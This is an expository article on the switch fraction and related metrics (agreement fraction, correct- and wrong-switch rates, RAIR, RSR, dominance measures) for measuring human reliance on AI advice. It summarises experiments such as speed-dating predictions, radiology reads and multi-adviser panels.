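# Switch fraction as a measure of appropriate reliance on AI advice

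## What does the switch fraction count?

The switch fraction measures how often people abandon their own answer for an AI model's. Researchers use it in experiments where participants get a model's answer as advice on a question, such as whether a dog's X-ray shows a certain abnormality or whether two people on a date will want to meet again. They take the cases in which a participant initially disagreed with the model and calculate the share in which the participant switched to the model's answer. The result ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who always does.

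These experiments are based on a common division of labour in which a model recommends and a person decides. The person is there to catch the model's errors, and is useful only if they reject wrong advice and keep right advice. Over-reliance is following advice that should have been rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that should have been followed. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as avoiding both, though some decision theorists dispute this definition.

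### One trial, two fractions

In the experiments of Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, who gave the measure its name, a trial runs as follows. The participant reads a profile of someone at a speed-dating event, with that person's ratings of their date for attractiveness, sincerity and the like. The participant predicts, yes or no, whether the person wants to see the date again. This is the initial answer. The screen then shows the model's prediction, and the participant may revise their own or leave it alone. Whatever stands at the end is the final answer. A disagreement is a case in which the initial answer differs from the model's, and the two fractions follow from that:

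**Switch fraction** = disagreements in which the final answer matches the model's ÷ all disagreements

**Agreement fraction** = cases in which the final answer matches the model's ÷ all cases

In a yes/no task, a participant who disagrees with the model can only keep their answer or switch to the model's. When there are more than two possible answers, they can also change to another answer that the model did not give. The definition counts this as a disagreement without a switch, even though the participant changed their answer. A participant who never disagrees with the model has no switch fraction, because the denominator is zero.

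### Why only disagreements count

Suppose a participant and the model both say yes, and the participant's final answer is yes. The agreement fraction goes up, but the participant would presumably have given the same answer without the model. Counting matching answers therefore does not separate people who rely on the model from people whose own judgement happens to match its answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for using the switch fraction.

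Agreement by coincidence can be very common. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each, or 1,320 possible findings in all. Of these, 91 were present, about 7%, and the form started with every finding set to "no". A radiologist who left the form unchanged would have been right 93% of the time and would have agreed with any accurate model about as often, without looking at its output.

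Leaving out cases of initial agreement does little harm as long as people do not abandon an answer that the model shares. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) checked this on a yes/no task in a pre-study with ten students, and none of them did. The main experiment therefore showed advice only when it contradicted the participant. Ten students are thin evidence, but the result is plausible, since a person who abandoned a shared answer would be going against both their own judgment and the model's. One drawback of the restriction is that the switch fraction misses cases where the person and the model start with the same mistake, even if the error goes unnoticed.

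An invented example shows how far the two fractions can part. Two people each make 100 yes/no decisions with the same model.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answer agrees with the model | 62 | 80 |
| Disagreements | 38 | 20 |
| Switches to the model's answer | 22 | 4 |
| Final answer matches the model's | 84 | 84 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Switch fraction | 22/38 = 0.58 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

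A and B have the same agreement fraction. When they disagreed with the model, A switched to its answer more than half the time and B switched one time in five. Most of B's 84 matches came from initial answers that were already the same as the model's.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write *a* for the share of cases in which the initial answer already agrees with the model's, and *s* for the switch fraction. If nobody leaves a shared answer, then

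agreement fraction = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

The total, *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.58 for A and 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 for B, which both come to 0.84. When *a* is large, 1 − *a* is small, so even a big change in *s* hardly changes the total.

Real data show the same pattern. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants worked on three tasks with advice from several AI advisers at once. When three advisers were unanimous, the average agreement fractions in the three tasks were similar, at 0.97, 0.91 and 0.93, but the switch fractions were 0.84, 0.56 and 0.63. Solving the equation for *a* gives roughly 0.8 in each task, though averages over participants need not obey the equation exactly. So participants seem to have agreed with the advisers at the outset in about four cases out of five, and differences in how they responded when they initially disagreed are hard to see in the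 agreement fraction.

The agreement fraction is still worth keeping because it measures how often the final answer matches the model's, which may be more useful to someone who cares only about outcomes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that each fraction was used in eight of them, often together.

The switch fraction is also based on fewer observations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) calls adoption of the AI's answer after a disagreement "a direct measure of reliance". One of its analyses had 206 trials with a disagreement from 27 participants, an average of fewer than eight per person. When a person has eight disagreements, one switch changes their switch fraction by an eighth.

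### The judge and the advisor

The answer, advice, answer-again procedure comes from psychology and predates the current interest in AI. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) studied what came to be known as the judge-advisor system. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes the gap this work was meant to fill. Research on group decisions mostly dealt with equal partners, and research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither covered someone who consults a doctor or a lawyer, where one party advises and the other has to decide. In the experiments, a "judge" forms an opinion alone, hears from an "advisor", and then gives a final answer for which the judge alone is responsible.

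Treffenstädt writes that for tasks with a choice between fixed options, psychologists usually measured advice-taking as the proportion of decisions in which the judge's final opinion matched the advice. This measure is now called the agreement fraction. It is coarse when there are few decisions, and many researchers preferred numerical estimates, where they could record how far a judge moved towards the advice.

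In many of these studies, the judge saw computer-generated numbers or earlier participants' answers instead of advice from a live advisor. Using a machine-learning model as the advisor therefore required very little change to the procedure.

### One step or two

In a two-step design, people answer, see the advice and may then revise their answer. In a one-step design, they see the advice before giving any answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these "human-first" and "AI-first" workflows, while Raees and Papangelis call them sequential and concurrent protocols. In psychology, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) similarly contrast decision makers who form a view before asking for others' opinions with those who start the task with hardly any view to revise.

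A one-step experiment doesn't record an initial answer, so researchers can't identify disagreements or switches and can compute only the agreement fraction. This partly explains why 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a two-step design. Four used a one-step design, some of them alongside a two-step design.

When individual initial answers are missing, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) partly gets around the problem by using a control group that decided the same cases without advice. Suppose 40% of the control group answer a case against the model, but only 30% of the group with advice do. The advice has then shifted 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 0.25. This method gives a rate for a group on a case but not for a person, because nobody knows which members of the advised group would have disagreed with the model without advice.

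The two-step design has its own drawback, because asking people for an initial answer seems to change what they do next. Fogliato and colleagues showed one group of radiologists the X-ray and the AI's findings together, and had another group enter provisional diagnoses before they could see the AI's. The second group agreed with the AI less, whether or not it was right, and the researchers were surprised at how rarely these radiologists revised a diagnosis that the AI contradicted. One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one considered first, which is the AI's answer in the one-step design and one's own in the two-step design. However, an earlier experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues, with lay participants, detected no anchoring effect. The switch fraction describes people who have already committed to an answer, so it may be a poor guide to a workplace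 where the AI's output is on the screen from the beginning.

### Reliance and trust

The switch fraction measures reliance, the behaviour of acting on advice, rather than trust, which is an attitude. This distinction goes back to the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See, and recent work on AI advice has largely adopted it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), for example, applies it to people who ask chatbots health questions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust more fully, as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party.

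Trust and reliance often go together, but either can change without the other. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis point out. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affected how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. Older papers distinguish the two terms less carefully. Yin and colleagues call switching a measure of "trust" and use the same word for participants' one-to-ten ratings of how much they trusted the model.

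### Catching the model's errors

Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. A better model would make fewer such errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that progress makes measuring over-reliance more pressing, because the remaining errors are harder to spot among convincing output, and the law and society will still require human oversight.

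*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how badly human oversight of AI advice can go. In its experiment, the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of trials, but they also overrode right advice in 20.8%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. They handled the advice appropriately in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by following the AI every time.

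The switch fraction doesn't show whether switching made a person's answers better or worse. Suppose person A disagrees with the model in 38 cases of a yes/no task and switches to the model's answer in 22 of them. Exactly one of the two is right in each disagreement, so every switch either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If the model was right in those 22 cases and wrong in the other 16, A ends up with all 38 correct. If the reverse is true, A ends up with none correct. The switch fraction is 0.58 in both scenarios, so researchers who want to judge reliance compute it separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

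## What have experiments found with it?

### The speed-dating experiments

Developers often publish a model's accuracy on test data, but the model may do better or worse in use. Yin and colleagues devised the switch fraction to study whether the published figure affects how much laypeople follow the model, and whether it still does after they have seen the model perform. They ran three experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

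In the first experiment, 1,994 participants each predicted the outcomes of forty speed dates. The instructions gave the model's accuracy on earlier cases (the stated accuracy) as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. After twenty dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's (the observed accuracy), which was 80% for everyone. All participants earned $1.50, and some, chosen at random, also earned ten cents for each correct final answer.

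Every group saw the same predictions for the forty dates. The researchers had trained four models that reached the four stated accuracies on 500 other speed daters but made the same prediction for every date in the experiment. If the 95% model had given better advice than the 60% model, participants might have switched more often because its answers looked more sensible. Because the advice was identical, differences in switching between the randomly assigned groups could be attributed to the stated accuracy.

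Before the feedback screen, participants who had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% generally switched more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The table shows the effect of stated accuracy on three measures as eta squared, the share of the variation between participants that stated accuracy accounts for.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
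| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Stated accuracy had a larger effect on the switch fraction than on the agreement fraction, which also counts cases where participants already agreed with the AI. The effect on switching was still modest, at 0.061, and about 94% of the variation in switching had other sources. After feedback, the effect of stated accuracy shrank by more than three quarters on all three measures. Participants' ratings of their own trust followed the same pattern as their behaviour, which is consistent with the researchers' description of switching as a measure of trust. The bonuses had no detectable effect, but the researchers warn that this may not hold when stakes are much higher, as in medicine.

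Switching rose from the first half to the second in all ten groups. This included the four groups that had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it score only 80%, although in three of those four the rise was small enough to be due to chance. Switching may have risen because the feedback screen showed nearly all participants that the model was doing better than they were. Only 68 of the 1,994 had been at least as accurate as the model. An exploratory analysis supported this explanation, as participants seem to have compared the model's score with their own more than with its advertised accuracy.

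The second experiment, with 757 participants, changed the model's observed accuracy to either 55% or 100%. When the model scored 100%, participants who had read that its accuracy was 90% still switched to its predictions more often than those who had read 60%. When it scored 55%, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

A third experiment, with 1,042 participants, varied the accuracy that participants observed. The model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half, then made the same predictions for everyone in the second. How often participants switched in the second half depended on the model's first-half accuracy, both when the stated accuracy was 50% and when it was 90%. The switch fraction again showed the effect more clearly than the agreement fraction. In the groups told 50%, if observed accuracy made no difference, chance would produce results this strong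 about three times in a hundred for the agreement fraction and about three times in a billion for the switch fraction.

### Track record and confidence

A model can also provide a confidence score with each prediction, which should be more informative about a single case than the model's overall accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 participants both kinds of information on the same speed-dating task. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy was 55% or 95%. The model's confidence scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1.

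In the second half of the experiment, the higher observed accuracy raised the switch fraction by 0.75 standard deviations, and the higher stated accuracy raised it by 0.19. Confidence had no detectable effect on switching. Participants still rated the high-confidence predictions as more likely to be right, so they had noticed the confidence scores. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch only when their belief in a prediction passes some threshold, so their belief can rise without changing their answers. They also suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

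The strong effect of observed accuracy may not be a sign of appropriate reliance. In the second half, every group saw the same predictions, of which 16 out of 20 were right, but participants who had seen the model do well earlier switched more often than those who had seen it do badly. Rechkemmer and Yin call such heavy reliance on an earlier record of 20 cases potentially irrational.

### Explanations

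*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared several ways of presenting the same explanatory content. Participants switched in 42.9% of disagreements overall. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and a text description by 6.5, while the other formats had no significant effect. Each doubling of the time people spent on their initial answer went with an 18% lower likelihood of switching.

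The length of an explanation may also affect whether people switch. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news with the help of a GPT model. Detailed explanations, compared with brief ones, roughly tripled the odds that participants would change their answer. But they changed only 51 decisions, and the plausible range for the increase in odds was 1.4 to 6.9 times.

### Panels of several AIs

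*More Isn't Always Better* tested whether people switch more when several AIs give advice. In its main study, 260 participants predicted incomes, repeat offending or speed-dating outcomes with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases. The number of advisers did not reliably affect the switch fraction, but how much they agreed did. The table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer.

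| Panel | Income | Repeat offending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advisers, unanimous | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Three advisers, split 2–1 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Five advisers, unanimous | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Five advisers, split 4–1 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Five advisers, split 3–2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Part of this gap may come from the cases themselves. The researchers did not decide when a panel would be unanimous, and the cases on which the AIs agreed may have differed in other ways, such as by being easier.

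More switching did not always lead to higher accuracy. In the income task, participants were no more accurate after hearing from a unanimous panel of three than before. The reported averages imply that this panel was right in only about half of the cases where a participant had initially disagreed with it, so switching made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected. Participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one. Accuracy improved after unanimous advice in the other two tasks, and after a 2–1 split in all three, even though participants switched less when the panel was split.

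A follow-up study gave the three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone. Participants in the dating task found these advisers more useful, but the switch fraction did not change significantly in any task.

### The usual range

When people choose between two answers with advice from a single AI, the average switch fraction is usually between about 0.3 and 0.6. They therefore keep their own answer in a large share of disagreements, often more than half.

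Conversations can produce much higher switch fractions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 123 students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and told participants the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the participant's initial answer, and 79% of participants switched. The share was 95% when the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% when it had been right in two, and 61% when it had been wrong in all four.

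| Study | Situation | Average switch fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | First speed-dating experiment | roughly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | One adviser, three tasks | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | All explanation formats together | 0.43 |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | Unanimous panels | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| Jones and colleagues | Fifth conversation with a language model | 0.61 to 0.95 |

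The figures in the last row are high partly because of the choice of questions. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked questions on which participants had been especially unsure, with an average confidence of 21 out of 100. Across all the conversations in which the model disagreed with them, participants switched less often the more confident they had been.

Switch fraction also varies with the task. With one adviser, participants in *More Isn't Always Better* switched in 54% of disagreements about income but only 33% of those about repeat offending. The researchers had reminded the second group how serious such predictions are in real life, and one participant wrote that they could not let the AI take responsibility.

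A model's track record strongly influences people when they can see it. When Jones and colleagues gave participants no feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

### Switching and accuracy

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adjust how often they follow an adviser when they know how good it is. The 545 participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s. In each transcript, three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and chose whether to take it. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five, and about half the participants learned its score before deciding.

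The researchers divided switches by all guesses, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed, so their figures are lower than switch fractions would be. If participants initially disagreed with the AI in two thirds of cases, as they would by guessing at random among three contestants, a rate of 22% would correspond to a switch fraction of about 0.33.

| AI's score | Switches, score hidden | Switches, score shown | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score shown |
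|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 3 of 5 | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Showing the score reduced switching to the two weaker advisers but made no significant difference for the best one. Participants who did not know the score expected the AI to be right about three times in five, whichever adviser they had. That guess was correct for the best adviser, so its score matched what people already expected, which may explain why showing it had no significant effect.

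When the score was hidden, participants switched to each of the three advisers about equally often, but following the weakest adviser lowered their accuracy by five points and following the best raised it by ten. (The changes of two points were too small to rule out chance.) This difference could not have been seen from the switch rates alone, although the tasks were not identical because each adviser came with its own five transcripts.

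A simple formula shows why. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical study of yes/no decisions, expresses the share of all decisions that change after advice as

share changed = share right before + share right after − 2 × share right both times

Swapping the decisions made before and after the advice doesn't change the switching rate, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% can involve as many changed decisions as a fall from 70% to 60%. The study treats the switching rate as a description of behaviour, not as a goal.

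In the fifth conversation of the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 79% of participants changed their answer, but accuracy changed little, falling from 51% to 47%. About 37% of participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and about 42% switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Participants switched 76% of the time when the model's arguments supported the right answer and 82% when they supported the wrong one.

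## How is it split by whether the model was right?

Those last two percentages, 76% and 82%, are the switch fraction computed twice, once for each kind of disagreement:

**Correct-switch rate** = switches to the model's answer when the model was right ÷ disagreements in which the model was right

**Wrong-switch rate** = switches to the model's answer when the model was wrong ÷ disagreements in which the model was wrong

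Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, people would ideally always switch to the model's advice when it is right (a correct-switch rate of 1) and never when it is wrong (a wrong-switch rate of 0). Decision theorists object that following advice can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports both rates alongside the pooled one. Doctors diagnosed synthetic patients with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each case. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise, so their correct-switch rate fell from 60% to 32%. The pooled switch fraction alone would show that doctors switch more when they trust the AI more, but not what kind of error high and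 low trust each led to.

### Eight combinations

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Person A from the earlier example made 100 yes/no decisions, disagreed with the model in 38 and switched in 22. Suppose A's initial answer was right in 70 cases and the model was right in 80.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Person A's cases | Counted in the switch fraction? |
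|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | No |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Yes, as a kept answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Yes, as a switch |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Yes, as a switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Yes, as a kept answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | No |
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | No |

Only the four middle rows are disagreements. A switched in 15 of the 24 disagreements where the model was right, for a correct-switch rate of 0.625, and in 7 of the 14 where it was wrong, for a wrong-switch rate of 0.50. The pooled figure of 0.58 is the average of these two rates, weighted by the 24 and 14 disagreements.

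### What switching does to accuracy

A starts with 70 right answers, corrects 15 wrong ones and abandons 7 right ones, and so ends with 70 + 15 − 7 = 78.

The same sum works for anyone. The answers that are right at the start are those that stay right plus those that the person later abandons. The answers that are right at the end are those that stay right plus those that the person has corrected. Subtracting one from the other leaves

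change in right answers = wrong answers corrected − right answers abandoned

This holds for any number of options and whatever the reason for the change. In a yes/no task where nobody leaves a shared answer, the split rates can be put into it:

change in right answers = (correct-switch rate × disagreements in which the model was right) − (wrong-switch rate × disagreements in which the model was wrong)

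For A, the net gain is 0.625 × 24 − 0.50 × 14 = 8 right answers. Whether advice helps depends on the number of disagreements of each kind as well as on the two rates. If A kept the same rates but the model were right in 14 disagreements and wrong in 24, A would lose about three right answers.

The gap between the 24 and the 14 is the model's lead in accuracy. Cases where both are right count equally towards both scores, so the difference of 10 between the model's score (80) and A's initial score (70) must come from the disagreements. If a person is more accurate than the model, more of the model's contradictions will be wrong than right.

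A ends up with 78 right answers, two fewer than the model, because of the answers A kept. Of those, 7 were right when the model was wrong, and 9 were wrong when the model was right.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The best-known version of the split has other names. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also wanted to separate reliance from coincidental agreement. They consider it important, especially ethically, whether an AI talked someone out of the right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. They proposed two measures that take the initial answer into account:

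**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = wrong initial answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong initial answers followed by right advice

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = right initial answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right initial answers followed by wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues left out cases where the person and the AI initially agreed, in which reliance and coincidence look the same. They also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a person abandons an answer that the AI shares. They regard cases where both were wrong and the person then finds the right answer as collaboration, which they set aside.

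In a yes/no task, RAIR is the correct-switch rate and RSR is one minus the wrong-switch rate. This holds for RSR because when a wrong model contradicts a person, the person's first answer must have been right, and they can only keep it or switch. Person A has a RAIR of 0.625 and an RSR of 0.50. The ideal is 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach it, since some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

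They tested the measures in an experiment with 200 people, one of whom they excluded. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which gave them plenty of wrong advice to study. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it most highlighted in the review.

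| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting raised RAIR by nine points, an effect of borderline statistical significance, and had no detectable effect on RSR. After advice, accuracy rose slightly in the group with highlighting and fell slightly in the group without it, and the difference between these changes was significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people accept right advice and did not merely make them follow the AI more often. They may be right, but the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in RSR.

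They also take the high RSR in the verdict-only group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this is doubtful because the group switched about 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Its RSR may reflect little more than a reluctance to switch. Its loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because participants were right more often than the AI. When the two disagreed, the AI was therefore wrong more often than right, and participants switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

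For Schemmer and colleagues, reliance counts as appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither group managed this. They express the requirement as

RSR × disagreements in which the AI was right to be rejected > (1 − RAIR) × disagreements in which the AI was right

where the first set of disagreements consists of right initial answers followed by wrong advice. In other words, a person must keep more right answers than wrong ones when the AI disagrees. A fails, with 7 against 9. The inequality is only half of what the definition needs, however, because it compares the result with the AI's accuracy and not with the person's own. Someone who is more accurate than the AI and never switches would satisfy it without improving at all. To beat their own initial score, they must also correct more answers than they abandon, as A does with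 15 against 7.

Other experiments on explanations have found different patterns. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown with confidence scores raised RSR but lowered RAIR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), a two-part study with 274 participants, found that people relied more on wrong recommendations when explanations included examples of similar cases. These results need not conflict, because "explanations" covers many different things. But one score would also rise and the other fall if people had simply become more or less ready to switch.

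### More than two possible answers

With three or more options, a person and a model can disagree and both be wrong. The correct-switch rate still equals RAIR if each question has a single right answer, because correcting a mistake then means taking the model's answer. But the wrong-switch rate can no longer be calculated from RSR.

In 20 disagreements on four-option questions where the model was wrong, the person's initial answer might have been right in ten and wrong in the other ten, but different from the model's.

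| Initial answer | Kept it | Took the model's wrong answer | Moved to another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (10 cases) | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong (10 cases) | 2 | 7 | 1 |

RSR uses only the ten cases with a right initial answer, so it is 7/10 = 0.70. The wrong-switch rate uses all 20 cases and is 9/20 = 0.45. Subtracting that from 1 would suggest an RSR of 0.55. Much of the difference comes from people exchanging one wrong answer for another, which shows that they accepted bad advice but does not lower accuracy. RSR also counts the person who left a right answer for a third option as a failure of self-reliance, although that person did not take the model's answer.

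He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, ran into this problem with 249 people and four-option questions in logical reasoning. Their scheme labels a right initial answer followed by any wrong final answer "negative AI reliance", even if the final answer is one that the AI did not recommend. Along with the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR, they report accuracy given initial disagreement:

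**Accuracy with initial disagreement** = disagreements in which the final answer is right ÷ all disagreements

This score includes the cases where both were wrong, and it gives a single figure for how well people resolve disagreements. It doesn't show whether their mistakes came from following the AI or from ignoring it. Person A's score is (15 + 7)/38 = 0.58, which equals A's switch fraction only because A happened to keep as many right answers as they abandoned.

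The split also leaves very few cases per person. He and colleagues gave participants two batches of six questions, and the AI was wrong on two in each batch. A participant's RSR for one batch therefore uses at most two answers and can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the participant initially got both of those questions wrong, RSR is undefined.

### The choice of denominator

Researchers also use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" for several different fractions. Here are four ways to score the same 100 decisions by person A.

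| Denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 13/20 = 0.65 | 9/80 = 0.11 |
| Disagreements in which the model was wrong, or right | 7/14 = 0.50 | 9/24 = 0.38 |
| All disagreements | 7/38 = 0.18 | 9/38 = 0.24 |
| All cases | 7/100 = 0.07 | 9/100 = 0.09 |

A's main fault is following the model too much if judged by the top two rows, but following it too little if judged by the bottom two.

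The top row is what Casolin and colleagues call the traditional view. It needs no initial answer, so it also works in a one-step design. Its over-reliance score includes the six cases in which A and the model made the same mistake independently, so it is a poor measure of the model's effect on A. But it shows that A failed to catch 65% of the model's errors, which is useful to someone who employs A to catch them.

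Srinivasan and Thomason use the denominators in the second row, which give the wrong-switch rate and one minus the correct-switch rate. The third row follows the formulas in the appendix of the review by Raees and Papangelis. Under these formulas, the over-reliance score falls when the model is wrong less often, even if the person responds to wrong advice the same way. If the model had been wrong in only 4 of A's 38 disagreements and A had still switched in half of those 4, the score would have dropped from 0.18 to 0.05.

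The fourth row measures how much harm each kind of error does overall. It can make a serious weakness look small when the model is rarely wrong. The 9.7% rate of correct overrides in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise looks low partly because it is a share of all trials, including those where the advice was right.

An overall score can also rise without any improvement in how people handle wrong advice. In the same experiment, adding explanations raised the share of trials that participants handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall score rose because participants followed right advice more often, and the advice was right in most trials.

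### The dominance view

Medical researchers testing computer programs that suggest diagnoses were counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right well before the recent work on AI advice. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, developed such counts into measures of how far a technology dominates its users, for better or worse, and illustrated them with four medical case studies. They call the harmful side "automation bias" and the helpful side "algorithm appreciation".

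Their measures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a bad response with the odds of a good one. For wrong advice, let *b* be the right answers that people abandon, *g* the right answers that they keep, and *N* the total number of cases. Then

automation bias = [*b* ÷ (*N* − *b*)] ÷ [*g* ÷ (*N* − *g*)]

A value above 1 means wrong advice misled people more often than they resisted it. For A, *b* and *g* are both 7, so the value is 1. The matching measure for right advice compares the 9 wrong answers A kept with the 15 A corrected, and comes to 0.56.

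Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, prefer these ratios to the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR. They argue that rates based only on disagreements are harder to interpret and less precise, whereas the odds ratios use the whole sample. But the odds ratios don't seem to be more precise. If A made another 900 decisions and agreed with the model in all of them, the 0.56 would become 0.60, which is 9 divided by 15. The agreements barely affect the result, and the uncertainty still comes from the 24 disagreements. The ratio is also no easier to interpret. Campagner and colleagues themselves write that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0, but by their formula it equals 1 when RSR is 0.5, as A's figures show.

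The two measures they call dominance strength and dominance orientation are more useful. Strength is the share of all cases in which people change their answer. Orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes. Their product is the change in accuracy, by the identity above. A changed 22 answers in 100, 15 for the better and 7 for the worse, so the strength is 0.22 and the orientation is (15 − 7)/22 = 0.36. Multiplying them gives the gain of eight points.

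Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four studies with 330 clinicians in total. Two of the studies had almost the same agreement fraction:

| | Spinal X-rays | Knee MRI scans |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Dominance strength | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Dominance orientation | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Implied gain in accuracy | about 9 points | about 1 point |

The clinicians who read MRI scans hardly changed their minds. They kept a wrong diagnosis roughly six or seven times for each time they accepted the AI's correct one. The X-ray result is more encouraging, but it comes from seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each, so nine percentage points amount to about eight answers.

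### Which measures researchers use

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view of reliance, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' view, and two used the dominance view. The number of experiments that used each measure was as follows.

| Measure | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
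| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 (the appendix lists 7) |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 5 |

Much of RAIR's use comes from a few researchers. Gadiraju and He co-authored the papers on five of the ten experiments that used it, and Kühl, who helped devise it, co-authored those on another three. Over-reliance appears more often than under-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers have somewhat neglected people's failure to use good advice.

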